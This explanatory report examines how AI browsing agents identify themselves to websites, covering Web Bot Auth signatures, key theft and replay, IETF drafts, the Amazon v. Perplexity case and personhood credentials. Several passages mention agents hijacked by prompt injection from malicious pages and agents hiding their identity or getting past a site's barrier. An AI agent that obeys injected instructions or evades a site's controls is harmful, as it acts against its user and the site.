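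IP addresses are harder to fake, but they show whose network a request came from, which may not be the company that runs the agent. A small operator typically rents servers from a cloud provider. The provider and the operator both list the same addresses, so they do little to identify the operator. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

An operator could instead agree on a secret password with each site. That is practical for a few sites but not for the whole web. If the operator used the same password everywhere, any site that received it could impersonate the agent.

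### How public-key signatures work

Public-key signatures remove the need to share a secret. The operator's software generates two linked keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The private key turns a message into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = true or false

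If anyone changes a single character of the message, the check fails. The public key can't create signatures, and working out the private key from it would take far more computing power than anyone has. A site that stores the public key therefore can't impersonate the agent, and the operator can safely publish one public key for every site to use.

### What happens when a signed agent visits

Suppose a company at travelbot.example runs the traveller's agent in the cloud. The company generates a key pair, keeps the private key on its servers and publishes the public key in a file called a key directory, at a fixed location on its domain.

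When the agent requests a page from airline.example, its software assembles a short text from details of the request and signs it. It then adds three headers to the request. One contains the signature, one lists what the signature covers, and one gives the address of the key directory. The table shows an invented request sent at noon UTC on 1 December 2026:

| Part of the request | Example value | Meaning |
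|---|---|---|
| Destination ("@authority") | airline.example | The site that the signature is for |
| Signature-Agent | The secure web address of travelbot.example | Where the airline can find the public key |
| created | 1796126400 | When the agent signed, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| expires | 1796126460 | When the signature stops being valid, here 60 seconds later |
| keyid | poqkLGiymh… | A code computed from the public key, so the airline can pick the right key from the directory |
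| tag | web-bot-auth | What kind of signature this is |
| Signature | A long string of characters | The result of signing everything above |

The airline's server fetches the directory and finds the key that matches the keyid. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, then checks the signature. The server can keep a copy of the directory instead of fetching it for every request. A company that handles the site's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can do the whole check for the airline.

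Meunier and Major distinguish three outcomes. A request is verified if every check succeeds, invalid if one fails, and unverified if the airline can't complete a check, for example because the directory is unreachable. They recommend handling unverified requests with the site's existing bot defences.

The airline then admits the verified agent, limits its requests or blocks it, depending on its own policy. A valid signature doesn't guarantee entry. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests but still got stuck at Turnstile on Fayolle and colleagues' honeysites. But signatures let the airline set a rule for one operator's agents and apply it wherever their requests come from. If a signed agent shares an address with hundreds of people, the airline need not block or limit it because of what the others do.

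Checking signatures carries a risk for the site, because the visitor chooses the address that the site's server fetches. A malicious visitor could give the address of a machine inside the site's network, or of a file large enough to overwhelm the server. Meunier and Major advise sites to refuse internal addresses and limit the size and duration of each fetch.

### Copied signatures

The connection is encrypted, so a copy of a signed request would normally have to come from somewhere that handles it after decryption, such as the airline's logs. The airline accepts the copy only if all of these hold:

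- Verify(public key, message, signature) = true
- the destination in the message is airline.example
- created ≤ current time ≤ expires

A copied signature won't work at another site, because it covers the destination, and it expires after a minute. Within that minute, someone could reuse it at the airline's site, even on a different request, because the minimum signature doesn't cover the page, the type of request or any data sent with it.

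An operator can have the agent sign those details too, but the draft doesn't require it. Meunier and Major point out that most automated requests only read pages, and that signing uploaded data would force agents to hold all of it in memory first. Leaving the data unsigned by default is reasonable for crawlers, but it suits a booking agent less well, because the airline cares most about the requests that submit passenger and payment details.

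A shorter lifetime gives anyone who copies a signature less time to use it. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare's guide for operators, *Web Bot Auth*, suggests that a minute is often enough. If the lifetime is too short, though, a slow connection or an inaccurate clock can make a legitimate request fail.

A nonce, a random value that the agent uses only once, can prevent someone from reusing a signature even before it expires. The site rejects any nonce it has already seen, so it must remember each one until its signature expires and share the list among all its servers. In their June 2026 draft, Meunier and Major advised agents to include a nonce. In September they dropped that advice and deferred to the older, general standard for signing web requests.

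Checking every signature also takes computing time, so a site may check once and then give the agent a cookie for later requests. Anyone who steals the cookie can use it, and a cookie that still works after the signature expires defeats the purpose of the signature's time limit.

### Stolen keys

A stolen private key is far worse than a copied signature because the thief can use the key to sign new requests to any site, and those requests look exactly like the operator's own.

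The draft provides no way to revoke a key. If a key is stolen, the operator can only remove it from the directory and publish a new key. Sites that have stored the old directory keep accepting the stolen key until their copy expires, which takes up to one day in the examples that Cloudflare and the draft give. The operator has no way to warn every site sooner.

Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that acts faster. Short lifetimes limit the reuse of copied signatures, but a thief who has the key can keep making new signatures until sites stop accepting the key. An operator can limit the damage by using a separate key for each of its agents, as the draft recommends.

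Sites could shorten the period of danger by refreshing their copies more often, though this would require more fetches. They should not discard a stored key just because the directory is temporarily unreachable. Otherwise, a fault on one operator's server would stop sites across the web from recognising its agents.

In a routine key replacement, the operator publishes the new key beside the old one, switches to it and later removes the old one. Sites still recognise the agent because they identify it by the directory's address, which has not changed. For the same reason, anyone who takes over the operator's domain can publish their own key and impersonate the agent.

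A thief may also try to misuse keys that are already public. At a November 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Someone who copies a key this way still can't sign with it. They also can't claim travelbot.example's signed requests as their own by changing the directory address in them, because the signature covers that address.

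A site can still misidentify an agent if it stores keys without recording where they came from. Suppose it has stored a fraudster's public key from an earlier visit. If the fraudster later signs a request but names OpenAI's directory, the site may find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI. The draft therefore requires sites to look up each key together with the address where it was published.

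### An unfinished standard

The IETF formed its Web Bot Auth working group in October 2025. At the November meeting, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the drafts and asked the group to define the problem first. Campbell suggested mutual TLS, in which the visitor proves its identity while setting up the encrypted connection.

Meunier and Major instead put the proof of identity, a signature, in the request itself. When a company such as Cloudflare receives a visitor's connection, it forwards the request with its signature, so the site's own server can check the signature too.

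The group planned to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. It missed that date and in July was still discussing both the signature draft and a second proposal. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a credential that would show who had vetted a bot without showing which bot it was. Each proposal had 40 minutes on the agenda (IETF, 2026).

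On 1 September the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft as its own document, aiming to make it a standard. The group will work from this text, which may still change a great deal before approval. The current version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

The drafts have already changed enough to cause practical problems. The adopted version requires every signed request to include the address of the key directory, which the June version only recommended. It also requires that address to be in a newer format, with a label linking it to a particular signature.

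As of June, Cloudflare still followed older drafts in its guide and warned that its system would reject the newer format. An agent that followed the September draft exactly would therefore have failed the check described there. The mismatch should be temporary, since the draft lets sites accept the old format during the transition and Meunier works for Cloudflare. For now, an operator may need to check which version each site supports.

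### Who signs and who checks?

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the clearest example of a signed agent because outside researchers have observed its signatures. Amazon offers signing to developers who run agents in its AgentCore browser service. Google has said that its Google-Agent signs requests as an experiment. Major, who works at Google, co-wrote the draft.

Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites it protects and uses them to confirm members of its "verified bots" and "signed agents" programmes. An operator first registers its key directory with Cloudflare. The operator must sign the directory with each key it lists, which stops someone from registering a copy of another company's directory. Registration is Cloudflare's own requirement, since the IETF draft lets an agent identify itself to a site that has no record of it.

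Akamai, another large company that delivers and protects websites, supports the method, as does Amazon's web firewall. Fingerprint, which sells visitor identification, has a similar service. Help Net Security's *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots* lists agents from OpenAI, AWS AgentCore, Browserbase, Manus and Anchor Browser among those the service recognises. Fingerprint advertises "100% certainty", which could be close to true for agents that take part, but the figure doesn't measure how many others go unnoticed.

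The closest thing to an independent measurement concerns Meta. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome saw Meta begin signing a few of the requests from its Muse agent and from Meta-WebIndexer around 12 October. As long as Meta signs only a few requests, a site can confirm that a signed Muse request is genuine but can't assume that an unsigned one is fake.

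Nobody appears to have published the share of agent traffic that carries signatures. Signed requests are easy to count, but calculating their share also requires counting traffic from agents that no one has recognised. In HUMAN Security's June figures, the signed ChatGPT Agent accounted for far less of the recognised agent traffic than Comet, which runs on the user's machine.

Signing is harder for local agents. An operator can guard a private key on its own servers, but if it put that key in a browser extension, every user would receive a copy. The operator could give each user a different key, but the keys would then identify individual people, which Meunier and Major advise against. It could also have its servers sign the extension's requests, which would add a step to each one.

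### What a valid signature proves

If the signature in the example is valid, someone with a private key that matches a public key at travelbot.example signed a message for airline.example. The signature is strong evidence of who operates the agent only if the airline already knows who controls travelbot.example. A fraudster can register a plausible domain, publish a key and send valid signatures. If the airline blocks that domain, the fraudster can register another. Meunier and Major accept this limitation because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

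The airline also doesn't learn which model chose the flight, because the operator can replace the model and keep the same key. Some cloud browsers let the user take over temporarily, and the signature can stay the same when they do, so the airline may not be able to tell whether a person or a model made a particular click.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an operator would describe its agent's purpose and expected request rate. An agent could also sign a statement of its purpose in the request itself. Either way, the airline would know who made the claim but would still have to decide whether to believe it. The IETF group's charter excludes both defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions and tracking their reputations.

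An agent with an honest purpose can also be hijacked during a visit. If it reads a malicious page and follows a prompt injection, its software will keep signing its requests as before. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, makes the same point about permissions, since a hijacked agent would ignore the limits that a well-behaved one would respect anyway. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares checking the signature to learning who is at the door, which doesn't settle whether to open it.

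When an agent uses a browser that another company runs in the cloud, the draft allows both the agent and the browser company to sign the request. The site can then verify that the browser company forwarded a request from that agent, but not that the agent authorised the company to act for it. In the dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity, Cloudflare could have used these signatures to tell which BrowserBase visits came from Perplexity, but only if both Perplexity and BrowserBase had signed.

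A missing signature proves very little. Meunier and Major explicitly reject classifying a visitor as human, automated or evasive just because its requests are unsigned. The working group has also ruled out developing ways to tell non-participating bots from people.

### Who is behind the agent, and what did they allow?

A trustworthy operator can still have customers who commit fraud, and its signature doesn't identify which customer is behind a request. Suppose 10,000 people use travelbot.example and one of them has it try stolen cards on the airline's site. All their requests carry the operator's signature, so unless the airline has another way to tell the customers apart, it must either block them all or let the fraud continue. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with agents, because a site can identify the intermediary but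 not its user.

One partial remedy is a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. It could help the airline stop the card fraud without losing its other customers, but it doesn't show that an account's owner approved a particular purchase. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a new coalition, whose members remain unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF.

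Loosemore treats checking that approval as a separate step. After establishing who sent the agent, a service should check that the person's permission covers this exact action and that it hasn't expired or been cancelled. If the traveller authorised one ticket to Oslo on Friday for up to €200, a signed request for a €900 ticket would pass the identity check but fail the permission check.

Payment companies are building this kind of evidence into their protocols. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth. The signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can add information that helps a shop recognise the customer and take payment. This gives the shop more to check, but if only the agent has signed, the shop still has to trust the agent about what the customer wanted.

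Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, also has the customer sign a "mandate", which either approves a particular basket of goods or sets limits on the agent's purchases. If a traveller's mandate has a limit of €200, the airline can check the fare against that limit and later use the mandate as evidence in a dispute. The mandate's reliability depends on how it was signed, since somebody who has taken over the traveller's phone might be able to sign one too.

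Payment alone proves much less. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets that agents can use to pay for access, and made identity optional. A publisher that charges for an article may need only the money, but the airline also needs a passenger who meant to buy the ticket.

Loosemore recommends that services limit consequential actions whether or not an agent presents credentials. The airline could cap the amount an agent may spend, ask the traveller to confirm an unusual purchase, send a receipt and offer a way to cancel. The airline doesn't have to recognise the agent to apply these measures, so they also protect a customer whose agent uses an ordinary browser and doesn't sign its requests.

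## Will agents identify themselves, and can they be made to?

Whether an operator signs its agent's requests depends largely on how sites treat signed agents. Travelbot.example gains customers by signing if the airline lets signed agents book flights and blocks unknown automation. If the airline blocks every agent it recognises, signing only makes the agent easier to block.

A simplified formula shows how these incentives interact. Suppose signed agents get in on a share a of their visits and unsigned agents on a share u. A completed visit is worth v to the operator, and c is the extra cost of any terms that sites set for declared agents, such as fees. Signing then pays if:

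a × (v − c) > u × v

If a is 80%, u is 95% and sites charge nothing extra, the operator does better without a signature. Signing becomes the better choice if improved detection lowers u to 60%. If sites then charge declared agents 30% of what a visit is worth, the left side drops to 0.56 × v and the operator is again better off not signing. Detection can therefore encourage operators to sign, but sites can undo the effect by giving declared agents bad terms. Where a site admits no declared agents, a is zero and the operator gains nothing by signing. The formula leaves out penalties such as lawsuits, which make being caught without a signature worse for the operator.

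In the honeysite tests, Cloudflare's free controls probably stopped Manus because it had declared itself, and ChatGPT Agent got stuck at Turnstile despite its signatures. An agent that declares itself may also be charged for access. Wang and colleagues point out that "pay per crawl" schemes, which charge AI bots, work only if the site can recognise the bot.

Most developers don't promise to identify their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documentation for 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven had stable, published user agent names and network addresses that a site could check. These figures cover only what developers document, and some agents may identify themselves even though their documentation doesn't say so.

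Chris Taylor (2026), writing for the CAPTCHA company Prosopo, expects large, reputable operators to sign their agents' requests anyway, because they lose customers when they are blocked. That reasoning holds only if sites let signed agents in, and Amazon has given operators good reason to doubt that they will.

### What Amazon demanded of Comet

Comet is a Chromium-based browser from Perplexity whose assistant can shop in the user's own Amazon account. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive, traces the companies' dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

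In August 2025 Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet assistant working inside customers' accounts. It asked Perplexity to identify the assistant, and Perplexity refused. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint, as reported by PPC Land.

In the letter, dated 31 October, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Google Chrome, identify the assistant whenever it acted in the store, and respect Amazon's decisions about agents. If Perplexity had met the first two demands, Amazon could have seen which visits came from Comet. The third would have let Amazon use that information to keep Comet out. Perplexity did not comply, and Amazon sued in November.

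Amazon gave two main reasons for wanting to know whether a visitor is an agent. One was security, since researchers had shown that a malicious page could hijack Comet's assistant through prompt injection. The other was the quality of the shopping experience. Kaba writes that Comet may not choose the best price and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery.

Perplexity replied that an agent has the same rights as the user it works for. In a statement quoted by CX Dive, it accused Amazon of denying people the right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". On this view, a customer who is allowed to log in and buy batteries is also allowed to have software do it, and Amazon has no more right to be told about the software than it would about a friend doing the same.

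*Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on internet engineer Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork, gives this argument a technical basis. People already use browsers to block adverts, translate pages and read text aloud without asking a site's permission. A site's terms could forbid ad blockers just as Amazon's forbid undeclared agents. If breaking such terms made the browser's maker liable, sites could decide which software their visitors use.

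Rescorla also defends Comet's practice of identifying itself as Chrome. Other browsers built on Chromium, such as Vivaldi and Brave, send Chrome's user agent line much of the time so that sites don't disable features for them. Chrome's own line contains the names of Mozilla and Safari. This is a good explanation for Comet's Chrome label, but it doesn't explain the August update if Perplexity released it to get past a barrier meant for Comet alone.

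An Amazon spokesperson quoted in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) instead compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with the restaurants they order from. Comet resembles a personal assistant in that it works in one customer's account and on that customer's instructions, but it also resembles a delivery app because it belongs to a company that steers purchases for many customers at once and can change how it does so.

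Both companies have money at stake. Amazon sells prominent placement in its search results, which an agent can ignore. It has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature called "Buy For Me" that purchases products from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land. Yet it restricts outside agents in its own store, and in August 2025 it used robots.txt to turn away bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Perplexity would struggle to sell a shopping assistant that the largest online shop blocks.

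Identification wouldn't make the assistant any harder to hijack, but it would help Amazon with security. For example, Amazon could ask the customer to confirm a declared agent's purchases. Rescorla doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit, because every browser has flaws that criminals can exploit and Amazon's customers already face simpler kinds of fraud.

### What the courts have decided

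In March 2026 a federal district court in California ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet's assistant in Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out on 4 August.

The appeal depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Amazon met the loss requirement but not the access requirement.

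When a user gives the assistant a task, Comet takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. A model there returns instructions, and the browser on the user's computer carries them out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant can't gain access itself, they reasoned, because "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

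The judges also worried that, under Amazon's reading, customers who used an agent against a shop's wishes might be committing a crime, because the Act is a criminal law as well as a civil one. In a brief to the court, the Knight First Amendment Institute had raised a related concern about journalists and researchers, who study platforms with automated tools that work through volunteers' accounts.

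Amazon's lawyer had argued that the shopping would stop if the connection to Perplexity were cut, so the user could not be acting alone. Rescorla answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, so that the assistant worked without that connection. Amazon would presumably object just as much. But Rescorla is also wary of the court's distinction, because Perplexity can update the browser remotely, and a company could in principle use its customers' browsers to send requests from their computers that no customer had asked for.

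The ruling is narrower than news reports have made it sound. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) describes it as allowing Perplexity to shop on Amazon for users. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far, and they expressly left other kinds of claim open. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's article and commented on it, points out that this leaves Comet's users exposed, since they are the ones who agreed to those terms.

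The reasoning may not protect cloud agents, whose requests reach Amazon from their operators' servers. A court could more easily find that the operator of such an agent had gained access. If so, US hacking law would put the least pressure on local agents, for which signing is also hardest.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

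Amazon had meanwhile blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the shops Muse could use. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon began seeing a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms they had accepted. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them, according to Constantin.

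Amazon evidently recognised at least some of Muse's visits even though Muse didn't declare itself. About three weeks later, Meta began to sign a few of Muse's requests. Pressure from shops could explain the timing, but nobody has shown a connection, and a signature wouldn't have met Amazon's demand that Muse leave. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, so a is zero for those companies at the largest shop on the web.

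### Telling a person and telling a website

Amazon relies on its own terms to require agents to identify themselves because the main disclosure laws protect people rather than websites. Those laws require a company to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, but an agent visiting a website is usually dealing with software.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

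When the traveller's agent fills in the airline's booking form, no natural person is on the other side, so the article doesn't require disclosure. If the agent opens the airline's support chat and an employee answers, the duty to disclose probably does apply. A sentence in the chat could satisfy it, but a signature in the request's headers could not, because the employee would never see the signature.

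California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to interact with a person online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the purpose is also to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

The law's definition of a person includes companies, so a retailer could try to rely on the law, but it would face two difficulties. First, the law defines a "bot" as an account whose actions are all, or almost all, not the result of a person, which excludes the account of a customer who sometimes shops by hand. Second, an agent that pays the listed price for an ordinary order may hide that it is an agent without deceiving the shop about anything in the order.

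Technical guidance could eventually matter more than either law. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on how to identify AI agents and control what they may do. But the paper is mainly about agents that organisations use in their own systems, and NIST's guidance is voluntary, so it gives an airline no power to demand a credential from a stranger's agent.

### The case for asking agents to identify themselves

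*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for identification than Amazon does. It proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an ID linked to facts that others need, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. The paper compares AI systems to aircraft, since an investigator can look up one particular Boeing 747 as well as information about all aircraft of that model.

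They see IDs as most useful where a system can do a lot of damage, for example by making payments. They also expect much of the pressure to use IDs to come from those who deal with AI systems, who could refuse or limit any system without one. Such refusals lower u in the earlier formula. This requires no law, but sites must still be able to detect that an unidentified visitor is an agent.

An agent's ID doesn't show who sent the agent. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) link the agent to its user by extending the systems behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Their three credentials identify the user, identify the agent, and record the user's permission for that agent to act within stated limits.

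For the €200 ticket to Oslo, the airline would check the third credential's limit and expiry date, and that it names both the traveller and the agent. This gives the airline more information than a Web Bot Auth signature, which names only the operator. It also strengthens Perplexity's argument about users' rights, because the agent could prove that a customer had sent it, although the airline could still refuse the agent.

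A scalper's software won't carry any of these credentials, as Taylor points out. Supporters of identification can accept this, because a site could apply rules by name to the agents that sign and judge the rest by their behaviour. Taylor recommends this split. Prosopo sells the kind of detection needed to judge behaviour, but the conclusion doesn't depend on who draws it.

When some agents start to sign their requests, a smaller share of the detector's alarms are right. On the invented site, 10,000 of a million visits come from agents and half of the alarms are right. If 8,000 of those agents start to sign, 2,000 remain among the 990,000 people. The detector flags 1,980 of them and the same 9,900 people as before, so only one alarm in six is right. The site wrongly flags no more people than before, and a larger share of the agents it catches are probably hostile, but it has less justification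 for blocking a visitor because of an alarm.

Knowing an agent's identity also reveals little about its intent. Taylor gives the example of an agent that behaves well for six months, then changes because its owner adopts a new business model. If the agent identifies itself, the airline can at least keep a record of what it did and hold its operator responsible. Taylor suggests that sites also set different rules for different sections, such as letting agents read the product catalogue but not check out. An airline that wants bookings from agents would have to let them check out and set its limits on other parts of the site.

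### Gatekeepers and privacy

If sites start to expect credentials, somebody has to decide which ones to accept. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signatures but objects to Cloudflare's role in approving agents. To join Cloudflare's list of signed agents, an operator had to apply, meet its policy and generate enough traffic. Cloudflare could remove an agent if its traffic dropped off. A new or specialised agent could therefore have a valid signature and still lack the approval that sites look for.

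The IETF draft partly addresses this problem, because it doesn't require registration and other companies now check signatures too. A small operator can use the standard to prove who it is, but sites don't have to let its agents in. Few site owners will write their own rules for agents they have never heard of, and most will probably keep the settings their provider suggests.

The companies shaping the system also profit from it. Cloudflare sells bot detection, decides which agents to list and has introduced ways to charge them. Amazon sells services that sign requests and check signatures, while keeping agents out of its own store. Nemethi's article appears on the site of an agent community that promotes its own verification scheme. Mozilla, which joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and others in supporting Perplexity in court, makes a browser and would suffer if sites could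 decide which software their visitors use.

Credentials can also expose the people behind agents. If an agent showed the same ID everywhere, sites could compare records and reconstruct what its user had read and bought. Chan and colleagues' idea of a separate ID for each instance would make this harder, as long as the link to the user stayed private. A delegation credential that names the user reveals more. An airline needs the passenger's name anyway, but a newspaper doesn't need to know whose agent is reading an article.

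To limit requests, a site may need to know only that an agent has some accountable operator, and Rescorla and Barnes have proposed a credential to prove roughly that. But the more anonymous the credential, the less a site can do about a customer who commits fraud. Someone would need the power to trace or cancel that customer's credential, which would make them another gatekeeper.

### Verifying people and devices instead

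Sites could ask people to prove that they are human instead of trying to identify agents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this. An issuer, such as a government, would check that someone is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials, then store one on their phone. When a site asked for proof, the phone would use cryptography to show that it held a valid credential without revealing whose it was.

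The design has two essential properties. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, so nobody can use it to create large numbers of accounts. And sites can't link a person's activity across the web, even if they cooperate with the issuer. A site can still recognise a returning credential by a pseudonym that works only on that site, which lets it enforce one account per person.

Private Access Tokens, which Apple introduced in 2022, let sites verify devices. When a site asks for a token, Apple checks that the request comes from a genuine device with an account in good standing. A separate company then issues the token. Apple doesn't learn which site the person is visiting, and the site doesn't learn who the person is. Visitors with a token can often skip a CAPTCHA.

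These tokens can show that a genuine device is present, but not that a human is using it. Taylor nevertheless describes them as proof of a human's presence. If an agent operates the browser on the traveller's own computer, the device is still genuine and the account is still valid.

Device checks can also exclude people. Rescorla objects to systems that let a site verify the software a visitor is running, because the site can then turn away people who use other software. Google proposed such a system, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023 and abandoned it after protests. A site that accepted only approved devices would also exclude people with old or unusual computers, and one that required personhood credentials would exclude people without the documents needed to get them. The credentials would have to be optional or easy to get to be fairer than the puzzles they replace.

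A personhood credential also doesn't show whether a person or an agent is using the site. Its holder can let an agent use it, and the site will receive the same valid proof. The shop may not mind if the agent is buying for a real customer, but the survey researcher probably will, because the answers may not be the holder's own.

Lending may not be a problem for the shop. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use the credentials to show that an agent works for a real person, without naming that person. The shop could then serve the agent and limit each person to two concert tickets, however many agents they sent. A reseller who wanted a thousand tickets would have to borrow or buy about 500 people's credentials.

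People might well rent out their credentials, as workers already sell CAPTCHA solutions. Renting a credential should cost more than buying a solution, because each person has only one credential and a site can ban it after the first abuse, whereas a worker can solve CAPTCHAs all day. How much more depends on how many people are poor or careless enough to agree.

The limit stops one fraudster from collecting the survey researcher's fee many times, but it doesn't stop real people from each sending an agent once. The researcher could require a face scan before every answer. That would prevent most lending, but it would also drive away many honest respondents, and a person could still sit in front of the camera and type what a chatbot told them.
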